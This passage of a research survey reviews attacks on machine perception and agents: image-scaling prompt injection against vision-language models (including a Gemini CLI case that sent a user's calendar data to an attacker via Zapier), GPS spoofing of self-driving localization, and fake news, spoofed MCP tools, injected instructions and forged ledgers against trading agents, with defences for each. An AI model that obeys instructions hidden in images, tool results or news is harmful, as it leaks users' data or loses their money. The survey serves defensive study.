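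Some current models don't need images of a fixed size. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes models that resize every image to one size from those that work at several resolutions and largely keep the original scale. But according to Trail of Bits, the software around a model may shrink large uploads even if the model could accept them.

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image. The program shrank it, which made hidden instructions legible, and the model followed them. The model used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

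The theft also required the Zapier connection's default configuration, which approved every action without asking the user. Gemini CLI did not show users the shrunken image, and Vertex AI Studio showed them the full-size version while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits first had to work out how each product resized images. The company published working demonstrations but no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack would work against ordinary users.

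*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes a program that adjusts an image after each reply from the target model. The program succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another. This is weak evidence, because the experiment covered only one model and 20 images, and the abstract gives a different success rate, 84.5%. The paper also calls the changes imperceptible without testing whether people notice them.

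### Removing the cause

The direct remedy for an attack that relies on a few pixels counting too much is to make all pixels count equally. Area scaling does this by averaging all the pixels in each block, as in the right-hand column of the example. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks specifically against it. Both produced the wrong label every time, but the hidden picture was visible in every image. One typically had to change about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. Area scaling is slower than keeping only some pixels, and it can blur details that the model needs.

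The researchers also proposed a filter for systems that have to keep a vulnerable resizing method. Before resizing, it replaces each pixel that the method will use with the median, or middle value, of its neighbours. The filter blocked all the standard attacks and restored the original label for at least 99.6% of the attacked images, and about 99% of ordinary images kept their labels. With a faster version, which uses a random neighbour instead of the median, 88% to 98% of images got the right label.

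The researchers also tried attacks designed to beat the median filter. These had to change about 40% of the neighbouring pixels to work, and changing 20% already left obvious traces. Quiring and colleagues consider this a rare success for a defence in machine learning, and think it was possible because resizing is simple enough to analyse completely. But in all of these tests the attacker was trying to hide an entire unrelated picture, and some attackers need much less.

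### Attacking the resizer and the model together

An adversarial example needs only a small change to the image that the model receives. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, put that change into the pixels that the resizer uses, exploiting weaknesses in both the resizer and the model it feeds. Their attacker saw only the system's final label and searched for a suitable change by submitting thousands of versions of an image.

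Geometry explains most of the advantage. When an image is shrunk by a factor of 3 in each dimension, each pixel of the small image corresponds to nine in the large one. If all nine count equally, the attacker must change all of them by d to change the small pixel by d. If only one counts, changing that one by d is enough. The size of a change is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is 3d in the first case and d in the second. The change needed to attack through a vulnerable resizer should therefore be about a third as large.

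The results for ordinary photographs fit this estimate. The table shows results for one of the two search methods after 20,000 queries per image, with sizes adjusted so that large and small images can be compared.

| Target of the attack | Median size of the change | Success with a change of at most 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.94 | 53% |
| Model and unprotected resizer | 0.28 | 90% |
| Model and resizer with median filter | 0.68 | 67% |

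On a set of face images, the median change fell from 3.58 for an attack on the model alone to 1.17 at a ratio of 3 and 0.70 at a ratio of 5, again close to a third and a fifth of the original value. The gain came from designing one attack for both components. A search on full-size images that did not exploit the resizer was only slightly better than attacking the model alone. Making an adversarial example and then hiding it was much less effective than the joint attack.

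The median filter helped less than in 2020 because an attacker can shift a median slightly by changing very little. Suppose five neighbouring pixels have the values 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102. To raise their median from 100 to 200, an attacker must change three of them by about 100 each. To raise it to 101, they only have to change one pixel by 1. Hiding an unrelated picture requires many large shifts in the median, whereas small ones are often enough for an adversarial example.

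Gao and colleagues tested five defences, and four failed to remove the attacker's advantage. These four were the median filter and three detectors from *Decamouflage* (2020), which look for traces of a hidden picture. The joint attack changed the images so little that they resembled ordinary ones on the detectors' measures. The fifth defence, the random filter, removed the advantage because, averaged over its random choices, it gives every neighbouring pixel equal weight, much as area scaling does.

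The two research groups therefore disagree less than the four failures suggest. Both favour resizing that weights all pixels equally. Gao and colleagues recommend building it into the system instead of adding a filter to a vulnerable resizing method, but acknowledge that replacing the resizer may mean retraining the model. Even with a new resizer, an attacker can target the model alone, which worked 53% of the time in the table.

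The joint attack also worked against Tencent's commercial image-analysis service, where it raised the success rate from 21.8% to 51.7% with 3,000 queries per image at a cost of $1.18.

### Detecting a hidden picture

Secure resizing can block an attack without revealing it. The owner of a training set may want to know which images someone has altered, and the operator of a closed system may be unable to replace its resizer. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares old and new detectors for such cases.

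The pixels that carry a hidden picture lie on a regular grid, which produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum (a description of the image as a sum of waves). A detector that checked those places for peaks made no mistakes on images with a whole hidden picture. A detector from *Decamouflage* that counted peaks anywhere did no better than guessing, because ordinary objects such as a car's radiator grille can also cause peaks. When the attacker hid just a small mark, such as a backdoor trigger, the best detector was right only about 90% of the time.

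Attackers who knew how the frequency detectors worked could evade them, though hiding a whole picture from one of these detectors also weakened the attack. The researchers argue that detectors that compare pixels directly should resist such attackers when a whole picture is hidden, and they recommend using both kinds together. They left out the joint attack by Gao and colleagues because it depends on the model, so their near-perfect results do not show whether a detector could catch it.

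A more recent type of image hides text in a textured scene, such as foliage or woven fabric, instead of using a grid. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had an image generator work the shapes of letters into the scene's light and dark areas. The texture obscures the text at full size, and shrinking the image removes the texture. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a model failed to report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it in the shrunken version.

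Across four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash, the method's average success rate was 58.75% when images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The rate fell to about 18% at 128 by 128, and to below 7% at 224 by 224 and 336 by 336. The method therefore mainly threatens systems that shrink images drastically.

Agents that read the hidden text also rarely took harmful actions. Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages and gave two agents tasks on those pages. One agent reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and the other in 30%, but each took a relevant harmful action in about 4%. The baseline rates were 2.3% and 1.7%, so the increase was five or six cases in 300, which could be chance.

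This work exposes a limit of the 2020 defences. In a separate test, area scaling and a median filter each reduced the success rate only from 68% to 67%. Equal weighting stops a few pixels from deciding the result, but shrinking still removes detail, and the smaller image can show something that a viewer missed at full size. Trail of Bits had already advised against relying on the choice of resizing method. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them and, where software does transform an image, showing the user the version the model receives.

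Zhao and colleagues propose a check called ScaleGuard. A model reads the text in the full-size image and in nine shrunken versions, and the system rejects the image if text consistently appears only in the small ones. This reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15% against an attacker who had adapted to the check. ScaleGuard wrongly rejected none of the 70 clean images in the main test, but with so few images, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as about 4%. It also needs ten readings per image, which could be too slow or expensive for a busy service.

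### Text and sound

Preparing other kinds of input can also cause a model to receive something different from what a person perceives. Markwood and colleagues altered the fonts inside PDF files so that software extracted different text from what a reader saw on the page. In DolphinAttack, researchers played voice commands at ultrasonic frequencies, which people cannot hear but systems such as Apple's Siri and Google Now picked up.

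A preview could help here too. A document system could show the extracted text beside the page, and a voice assistant could display the command it recognised before acting on it. Like the image preview, these previews would protect only users who look at them.

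## Do several sensors protect against one false signal?

A self-driving car may have nobody on board to check a preview, so its designers combine several sensors that can correct one another's false readings. Engineers call this sensor fusion. Researchers have studied attacks on it most closely in localization, which is working out where the car is. The car needs to know its position to within centimetres, because an error of less than a metre can take it off the road.

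Three kinds of sensor usually supply the car's position. A satellite receiver, such as a GPS unit, calculates where the car is on the globe. A laser scanner (lidar) measures the surroundings, and software matches the scan to a stored map. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which show how far the car has moved since its last known position. Each has its own weakness. Satellite signals bounce off buildings, small errors in the motion sensors add up, and rain or an outdated map spoils the laser matching.

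An attacker can falsify the satellite signal without touching the car. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin, so a receiver will accept stronger false signals and calculate a position the attacker has chosen. This is called spoofing. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ships in Russia from 2016 onwards. At the time, many researchers expected sensor fusion to protect cars from such signals.

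### How a Kalman filter weighs its sources

Most localization systems use a Kalman filter to combine data from their sensors. This algorithm keeps an estimate of the position and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Shen and colleagues found that 14 of the 18 papers on such systems at three leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used a Kalman filter.

Take a single dimension, the car's distance to the left or right of the lane centre. The filter holds an estimate x with uncertainty P, and it repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it shifts x by the movement that the motion sensors report and raises P slightly, since every movement adds some uncertainty. In the update step, it takes a reading z with uncertainty R from the satellite receiver or the laser system and computes

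K = P / (P + R),

new x = x + K(z − x),

new P = (1 − K)P.

P and R are variances, in square metres. K, the gain, is the share of the difference between the reading and the estimate that the filter adds to its estimate.

The filter also tests whether each reading is an outlier. It computes (z − x)² / (P + R) and rejects the reading, or limits its effect, if the result is above 3.841. If the filter's uncertainties are accurate, the result for a genuine reading exceeds this threshold only 5% of the time.

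Suppose the estimate is exactly right and a false satellite reading arrives that is 0.5 m off. The numbers are invented.

| | Filter certain, satellite reading uncertain | Filter uncertain, satellite reading certain |
|---|---|---|
| P before the reading | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| R of the reading | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Outlier test | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 (passes) | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 (passes) |
| Gain K | 0.1 | 0.9 |
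| Error after the reading | 0.05 m | 0.45 m |
| P after the reading | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The same false reading shifts the estimate nine times as far in the second case, because the gain depends on P's share of the sum of P and R. The outlier test gives the same result in both cases, because it depends on the sum itself, which is 0.10 in each.

As the last row shows, the filter now has a low uncertainty in both cases, although in the second its estimate is almost half a metre wrong. Suppose a correct laser reading with an uncertainty of 0.01 arrives before the car has moved. In the first case, the reading passes the test and roughly halves the error. In the second, the test gives 0.45² / 0.019 = 10.7, so the filter rejects the reading as an outlier. A less certain laser reading, with R = 0.09, would pass, but its gain would be so low that the error would only shrink from 0.45 to 0.41 m.

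### When the false signal takes over

Shen and colleagues looked for this problem in the filter of Baidu Apollo, a driving system that Baidu used in its robotaxis in China. The filter's reported error in normal driving was about 5 cm. The researchers changed the satellite readings in a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California. For each ten-second run of ten readings, they searched for the false positions that would push the estimate furthest to the side. A real attacker could not search like this, so the results are close to the worst an attack could do in ten seconds.

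In 71% of these strongest attacks, the error stayed under 50 cm. The researchers calculated that a car on a local road must be 89.5 cm off course to leave the road and 240.5 cm off to enter the oncoming lane. Combining sensors therefore helped. The first false reading could move the estimate by at most 6 cm, and five laser readings arrived to correct it before the next satellite reading. In an artificial drive without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 7.6 cm.

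But in 14% of the ten-second periods, the error grew exponentially and exceeded 2 m. The false signal had moved the estimate so far that the filter rejected the correct laser readings as outliers, as in the second case above. Each further false reading could then move the estimate again. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's uncertainty was high at the start, and about 12 times as high when the laser system's uncertainty was high during the attack. Both kinds of uncertainty come from sensor noise and imperfect algorithms, which an attacker in another car can neither see nor control.

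In the researchers' attack, FusionRipper, the attacker therefore waits for an opportunity. The attacker follows the car and at first shifts the car's satellite position by a small, constant amount. The car steers to keep its estimated position in the middle of the lane, so if the estimate moves right, the car moves left. Most of the time it hardly moves. A visible drift indicates that the filter is giving the false signal a lot of weight, and the attacker then increases the shift rapidly. In the Sunnyvale recording, the two stages together forced the car off the road from 98% of starting points, compared with 14% for the first stage alone and 10% for the second alone.

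The full test used six recorded drives, the one from Sunnyvale and five from a Korean dataset. Given up to two minutes, the attack reached the off-road distance from at least 97% of starting points in every drive and the wrong-way distance from at least 91.3%. It took about half a minute on average.

These rates are consistent with the finding that most ten-second attacks fail, because a patient attacker gets many chances. About 24% of the ten-second periods in the Sunnyvale drive allowed an off-road error. If the periods were independent, the chance of at least one such period in two minutes would be 1 − 0.76¹², or about 96%. They are not independent, so this is only a rough check.

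The rates are also for an attacker who uses the best settings for each drive. When the researchers chose the settings from trials on other drives, average success fell to 84.2% for the off-road attack and 80.7% for the wrong-way attack.

The researchers inserted false positions into recorded data; they did not transmit a false signal or attack a moving car. They had no suitable laser map for the five Korean drives, so they assumed a laser system that always gave the true position, which they argue made the attack harder. For the Sunnyvale recording, they also calculated how the car's steering would change its later readings, and the success rates stayed at 97.0% and 93.9%. They then ran the complete Apollo software in a simulator, where the car hit a barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in the other. Other companies do not publish their filters, so the study could not establish whether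 their cars had the same weakness.

### Checking the position against lane markings

Members of the same group later proposed detecting sideways drift by using a camera to measure a car's distance from the lane markings. Many driver-assistance systems already use this measurement to keep a car in its lane. Fully self-driving systems generally don't use it for localization, because it gives the car's position within its lane but not on the map. Detecting sideways drift requires only the position within the lane.

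Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, describe a system called LD³ that calculates the distance from the lane centre twice. One figure, D₁, comes from the fused position and a map, and the other, D₂, comes from the camera. The system keeps a running total of their disagreement:

new S = max(0, old S + |D₁ − D₂| − b).

It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. The allowance b stops ordinary differences from adding up. In normal driving the two figures always differed by less than 0.6 m.

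The researchers ran the FusionRipper attack 562 times on four recorded drives, and it succeeded in more than 98% of runs without the LD³ defence. LD³ detected every attack before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms in normal driving. It also made no mistakes on a 25 km drive at night.

These results are probably somewhat better than a fleet of cars would achieve. The researchers chose the allowance and threshold that worked best on the four drives, and a fleet would cover far more road. Even a rare false alarm would matter, because the system responds by stopping the car in its lane.

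Detecting the attack is not enough, because the car still has to steer during the seven seconds or so it takes to brake at highway speed. In one version, the car braked after the alarm but kept steering by the position estimate combined from its sensors. On one highway drive, more than 75% of the attacks still pushed it as far as the attacker wanted.

LD³ therefore changes how much weight each source receives. A Kalman filter normally uses the uncertainty that each source reports about itself, but Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker can control this figure too. LD³ adds its own measure of uncertainty. It sums how far each source has recently placed the car from the lane centre, then divides each sum by the geometric mean of the two sums. If the sums are 4 for the fused position and 1 for the camera, the geometric mean is 2, and the added uncertainties are 2 and 0.5. The source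 that would take the car further out of its lane gets less weight. With this rule, every car in the recorded drives stopped inside its lane, although four drifted over a lane line before stopping.

The researchers also tested the system on a car-sized vehicle in a parking lot, at 2 and 4 metres per second. With the defence on, the attacked vehicle stopped on average within 5 cm of the lane centre. Without it, the vehicle drifted more than 2 m and the researchers had to press an emergency button. The test covered the braking and steering but not the camera. The vehicle's software could not convert the lane lines it detected into distances, so the researchers took the lane position from the map and the unaltered localization data.

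An attacker who knows about the check can still do some harm. The researchers considered an idealized attacker who knows everything about the detector and controls the false position exactly. Even if the camera made an unusually large error at the right moment, this attacker could move the car by at most 1.29 m without triggering an alarm. That is just under the 1.3 m needed to leave the local roads in this test, but well over the distance needed to cross a lane line.

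A check that doesn't depend on the satellite signal can also be too inaccurate to help. The researchers tried an existing method that predicts the car's position from its steering and speed commands. It had worked well for drones, but for cars it was only slightly better than guessing. An error of half a metre can take a car out of a narrow lane, and on one drive with many turns the prediction was off by more than a metre on average within one second.

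Lane markings offer no protection at the many intersections that have none. In the recorded drives, only 15 of 1,813 attacks (0.8%) reached their goal on a stretch without markings. The researchers consider this gap acceptable because the attacker cannot predict when a take-over will occur.

### Choosing the moment of attack

The 2020 analysis found no significant link between the car's motion and the take-over effect, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) that acceleration and high speed make a filter more vulnerable. In their simulations, the filter gave more weight to satellite readings as the car accelerated.

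One reason is that the filter uses the car's estimated orientation to convert measured acceleration into movement. If the orientation is uncertain, harder acceleration makes the predicted position more uncertain, which raises P and therefore the gain. Other drivers can see a car pull away from a traffic light, so an attacker can use that as a cue instead of waiting a long time.

The researchers used a recorded Apollo drive to compare the two attacks. They added errors to the false positions and included a delay for the attacker's reaction.

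| Attack | Off-road success | Wrong-way success | Average time, off-road | Average time, wrong-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper (2020) | 59.5% | 45.5% | 20.2 s | 24.5 s |
| Motion-based attack (2025) | 82.0% | 73.5% | 16.6 s | 21.8 s |

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The new attack began in one of six phases of acceleration or steady cruising, while FusionRipper began at random points. The 2020 paper also tested FusionRipper with tripled position errors and reported success rates of 84.3% and 74.2%. Those rates are close to the new attack's rates here, but the 2020 test did not include the reaction delay.

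Unlike its predecessor, the 2025 study used a real vehicle. The vehicle, running Apollo 6.0, hit the curb after attacks on a straight road and in a turn, at speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second. Because broadcasting false satellite signals is illegal, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues inserted the false positions into the vehicle's data. They report no success rate for these runs. The experiment shows that a false position can pass through all of the software and affect the steering, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could make the receiver accept a false signal in traffic.

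According to the same paper, Apollo used this filter from version 2.0 to version 10.0, so the weakness found in 2020 is in a design that stayed in use. The paper also weakens the case for ignoring intersections, because cars often slow down, turn and accelerate there, and this is one of the situations the new attack targets. The 0.8% figure may be too low for an attacker who can choose when to strike, because it came from an attack without that control.

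### Defences for current vehicles

Europe's Galileo satellite system already offers a cryptographic check that a message is genuine, and a protocol called CHIMERA would do the same for GPS. But *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of self-driving vehicles in use have older receivers that cannot process these checks. Shen and colleagues noted in 2020 that an attacker may also get around authentication by recording genuine signals and replaying them.

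Aldeen and colleagues propose comparing manoeuvres instead of exact positions. A model that processes images and text uses camera pictures and the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn to describe what the car is doing, such as turning right or standing still. The system raises an alarm if the satellite positions don't match this description. They tested it on drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, altering the recorded satellite data to imitate three attacks: a turn in the wrong direction, a frozen position while the car was moving, and false movement while it stood still.

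The tuned models achieved F1 scores of 94% to 95%, compared with 23% to 32% for the same kind of model without tuning. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms in one figure. The tuned models recognized every wrong turn, every case of false movement, and 88% to 93% of the frozen positions.

The method would probably miss a slow drift that leaves the manoeuvre unchanged. FusionRipper, for example, can push a car a metre or two sideways while both the camera and the satellite data show it driving straight ahead. The lane-marking check can catch a small sideways drift but is of little use against a false position further along the same lane.

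Research on attacks has often left out sensor fusion. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, drones and ground robots. Researchers had tested only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combined sensors. Many published success rates may therefore be too high for real cars, where the camera may still show an object that an attacker has removed from the laser data. With so few tests, there is also little direct evidence of how much protection sensor fusion gives.

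### When extra sensors help

Redundancy works best when the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of two sensors gives a wrong reading 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, both are wrong about 0.11% of the time, or eleven times as often. These averages don't apply when an attacker can produce the shared cause at will.

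Duplicate sensors help against random faults but not against an attacker who knows how to deceive that type of sensor, according to Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*. A second GPS receiver on a car's roof would pick up the same false signal as the first. Tsai and colleagues recommend mixing different sensors and algorithms, but note that combining laser and camera data still fails against coordinated attacks on both.

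Some attacks use a single object to defeat different sensors. The survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues describes a specially shaped obstacle that neither the camera nor the laser system detects. Ordinary faults can also have a common cause, as when a bumpy road knocks both sensors out of position. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that simulated camera and laser faults in Apollo could cause unsafe driving. More than 60% of the safety violations they found in simulation also occurred with a real Apollo vehicle.

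Sources can also depend on each other in ways that a diagram of the sensors does not show. A car moves while its laser scanner completes a scan, which distorts the data, so some systems use satellite data to correct the distortion. In one attack covered by the survey, a false satellite signal corrupted this correction and therefore the laser data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical, because the attacker would need to know what the victim's scanner sees. Still, the attack shows that a car can have fewer independent sources than sensors, just as several news sites can all copy one report.

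Independent sources are not enough to protect a system if the attacker can influence how it weighs them. In the take-over effect, the attacker had not tampered with the laser system's readings, but the outlier test compared them with an estimate that the attacker had already shifted. LD³ avoids part of this problem by comparing the fused position with a camera measurement that the filter does not use.

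With only two position sources, a system can detect that they disagree but cannot determine from that alone which one is wrong. With a third source, it can use the median, which is harder to manipulate than the average. Suppose the laser system places the car 0 m from the lane centre, the camera places it at 0.05 m, and a false satellite signal places it at 3 m. The average is about 1.02 m. The median is 0.05 m, and it stays between 0 and 0.05 m whatever position the attacker sends. The median ignores how precise each source is, so it may be less accurate than a Kalman filter in normal driving. It also needs all three sources, and the camera can measure position only where lane markings are visible.

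## What happens when an AI agent's news, tools or records are falsified?

A self-driving car can compare several estimates of its position, while an AI agent that trades shares may have only one record of what it owns. Each trade changes what it owns, so an error in that record can affect one decision after another.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) attacks trading agents one part at a time. It divides an agent into four parts. Market intelligence gathers prices, news and social media posts. Strategy formulation is the language model's reasoning, guided by written instructions. Portfolio and ledger handling tracks cash, shares and past orders. Trade execution sends orders to a broker.

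The researchers tested two agent designs. An adaptive agent chooses its own next step, such as reading more news before it trades. A procedural agent always analyzes, decides and places an order, in that sequence. Each agent began with $5,000 and no shares and could trade about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index. The researchers replayed real prices from October 2025 and charged no fees. They ran one attack at a time and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the return for the month.

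| Attack | Adaptive agent, no attack | Adaptive agent, attacked | Procedural agent, no attack | Procedural agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 11.59% (with true news) | 5.26% | Not reported | 5.83% |
| Altered instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Forged trade records | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| False position reports | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The paper describes possible attacks on trade execution but tests none. It gives one figure per test, without stating how many runs produced it or which language model the agents used. Results can vary from run to run. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated 31 of its tests on trading agents three times, and the share of decisions that an attack changed differed by 4.2 percentage points on average between repeats. Monthly return is a different measure, but this variation suggests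 that its fall from 0.91% to 0.57% could easily be due to chance.

### Fake news

For the first attack, Yan and colleagues replaced the news and social media posts about some stocks with invented crises and breakthroughs, but kept the prices accurate. The adaptive agent returned 7.81% without the extra news, 11.59% with true news and 5.26% with fake news. True news had also led it to make bigger bets, and it kept making them when the news was fake. Its largest holding averaged 26% of the portfolio without the extra news, 43% with true news and 41% with fake news.

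*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a much larger test that measured decisions instead of returns. The attacker could only post publicly and knew nothing about the agent. The researchers added short invented items to the news that a simple agent read about 15 US stocks. The items changed the agent's action or order size in 62% of 3,750 trials. Two items alleging wrongdoing by company executives changed the decision in every trial. No decision changed in 150 control runs without an added item.

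The agent seemed to judge an item by how credible it sounded. One of the successful items stopped working when the researchers removed its reference to an official source, although the claim was the same. They tested this on one stock with five runs per version, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Invented technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to do nothing, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. In the second case, real indicators in the agent's input already supported the purchase. As with the loan applicants in the first section, the same false input can change one decision but not another.

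The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, but newer models were also vulnerable. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials with five of the strongest attacks, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every item labeled as adversarial, but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items looked like ordinary headlines. A test that labels its attacks could therefore make a vulnerable model look safe.

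A changed decision does not always cost money. In an account with $10,000 of its own money, a single fake item raised the final value by an average of $30 or $125, depending on the type of item. Na and colleagues found an attack that changed 97% of decisions, but a typical successful attack made no difference to the value of a $100,000 portfolio. For example, an order to sell has no effect if the agent owns nothing it can sell. Returns are also a flawed measure of an attack's effect, because they depend on what the market does next.

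*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a study in which altering headlines on a single day reduced annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.70. The effect on a market could be larger if many agents acted on the same altered headline.

An agent can also read a lot of fake news without changing most of its decisions. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent that traded Bitcoin and searched a news store before each decision. Although 69% of the items it retrieved were fake, only 26.67% of its decisions changed. That figure may overstate the effect of the news, because the researchers also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence.

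### False responses from tools

Agents often reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, such as one that looks up share prices. The agent sends a request, and the server returns data that the language model reads along with the rest of its input. When another party runs the server, every response crosses a trust boundary. According to Wang and Saxena, the broker Robinhood lets customers connect outside agents to their accounts through MCP, and two other brokers, Interactive Brokers and Public.com, also allow trading by agents.

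The protocol lets an agent fetch data, but the agents in *TradeTrap* had no check on whether the data was true. Yan and colleagues put a false server between the adaptive agent and its sources of prices and posts. The server worked normally until a set date, then returned invented data. Its false posts supported its false prices, so comparing the two would not have exposed the attack, just as comparing two satellite receivers does not expose a false signal that both pick up.

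On 22 October, the server reported that Microsoft shares had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple shares 60% to $100. The agent treated the low prices as a bargain and bought five Microsoft and nine Apple shares for $1,900. The next day the server reported prices of about $521 and $258, and the agent sold everything. On 24 October it stated that it still owned the nine Apple shares, and it made no trades.

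The agent's log shows a profit of $3,029 from these trades, but the purchase prices were invented. The shares would have cost about $4,800 at the true prices implied by the reported falls, but the agent had only $2,639. A real broker would have rejected the order or filled only part of it, and the agent would have learned that something was wrong.

Yan and colleagues think the model caused the error on 24 October by losing track of its holdings as prices changed rapidly. However, according to the log, that day's input included a reconciliation showing that the agent still held some of its shares, so a wrong record may have misled it. The paper gives only this three-day example and doesn't report a return, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it works or how much money the agent would lose.

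Attackers can also distort a model's forecasts with much smaller changes to prices. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) doubled the slope of a model's forecast by slightly altering past share prices. The attack required full knowledge of the model. The study did not test whether a trader or an agent would act on the forecast.

### Altered instructions

In another test, Yan and colleagues rewrote the agents' instructions to reverse the meaning of important market signals. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 0.89%. It made 391 trades instead of 47, and fees would have reduced the return further. At one point it had almost all its money in one stock. The procedural agent traded about as often as before.

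The paper calls this prompt injection, but the attacker edits the agent's own instructions, which requires access to the system. Wang and Saxena tested prompt injection in the usual sense by adding instructions to the news, and it changed only 14% of decisions. They explain the gap between 14% and 62% by the agent's orders to trade on news. The agent could follow a fake report without breaking any rule, whereas an injected instruction conflicted with its orders.

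This ranking may not hold for all agents. Na and colleagues studied a system of several agents with different roles that passed their conclusions along. Instructions added to social media posts steered 30% of decisions toward selling and 24% toward buying, compared with 22% and 19% for fake news articles. The instructions were slightly more effective here, but the difference could be due to chance. These figures are not directly comparable with Wang and Saxena's because Na and colleagues counted only changes to the action the attacker wanted.

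They also attacked the risk manager, which made the final decision, so no later component could correct the result. Text that claimed the authority to suspend its risk rules worked in 96% of cases for selling and 99% for buying. Replacing the goal of the trader, one step earlier, worked in only 18% and 14% of cases. The attacks differed in method as well as position, so the gap does not measure the effect of position alone, but it does show the danger of putting one agent in charge of both the safety rules and the final decision.

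At least one such attack may have happened outside the laboratory. Na and colleagues cite a report from March 2025 that an AI trading agent transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, after someone allegedly entered fraudulent instructions through its dashboard.

### Forged trades and false holdings

The agents in *TradeTrap* stored their holdings in a file and read it at the start of each session. At intervals, Yan and colleagues added false records to this file of the agent selling some of its shares and buying others, with real prices and plausible times. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's from 0.99% to −0.17%. The losses built up slowly and without extreme bets, so an owner might have blamed them on a poor strategy.

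The last attack left the stored records intact and changed only what the agent saw when it looked up its holdings. For the adaptive agent, the false report always showed its holding of one stock as zero, so it kept buying more. Because the stock's price rose, the agent's return increased from 7.81% to 9.83%, which would have looked like an improvement to an owner who watched only returns. But volatility, a measure of risk based on how much returns vary, also rose, from 13.7% to 20.1%.

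The procedural agent received the opposite false report, which always showed that it owned shares. It kept selling even after it had no shares left. The test allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later. A short seller loses money when the price rises.

In an invented example of the loop, an agent has $4,000 in cash and 10 shares worth $100 each, and its goal is to own no shares. Every day, it receives a false report that it still has 10 shares, and the share price rises by $5. Negative holdings are shares the agent owes.

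| Day | Price | Reported holding | True holding after the sale | Cash | True value of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 10 | 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $105 | 10 | −10 | $6,050 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $110 | 10 | −20 | $7,150 | $4,950 |
| 4 | $115 | 10 | −30 | $8,300 | $4,850 |
| 5 | $120 | 10 | −40 | $9,500 | $4,700 |

Each sale makes sense if the report is true. With a true report, the agent would stop after the first sale. The false report hides the effect of the sale, so the agent repeats it. If it sells q shares a day and the price rises by d a day, the total loss on day n is

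q × d × (n − 1)(n − 2) / 2,

which grows roughly with the square of the number of days. The agent's cash increases the whole time, which makes the account look healthy to anyone who checks only the cash.

In *TradeTrap*, too, the procedural agent's cash rose while the value of its account fell from $5,000 to $1,928.82. The paper's table lists this loss as 61.02%, but the two amounts give 61.4%. At its lowest point the account was 92% below its peak, and the agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times the account's value. A real broker would probably have demanded more collateral or closed the positions much earlier, and a loss limit outside the model could also have stopped the trading.

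A correct record of the trades existed throughout the test, but the agent did not read it. Comparing the reported holdings with that record would have exposed the attack on the first day. Ren and colleagues found that research on trading agents tests their data and trading signals thoroughly but rarely examines their books and records.

### Do fixed stages protect an agent?

Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents resist false news better than adaptive agents but fail when their records are false, though the results do not establish either claim.

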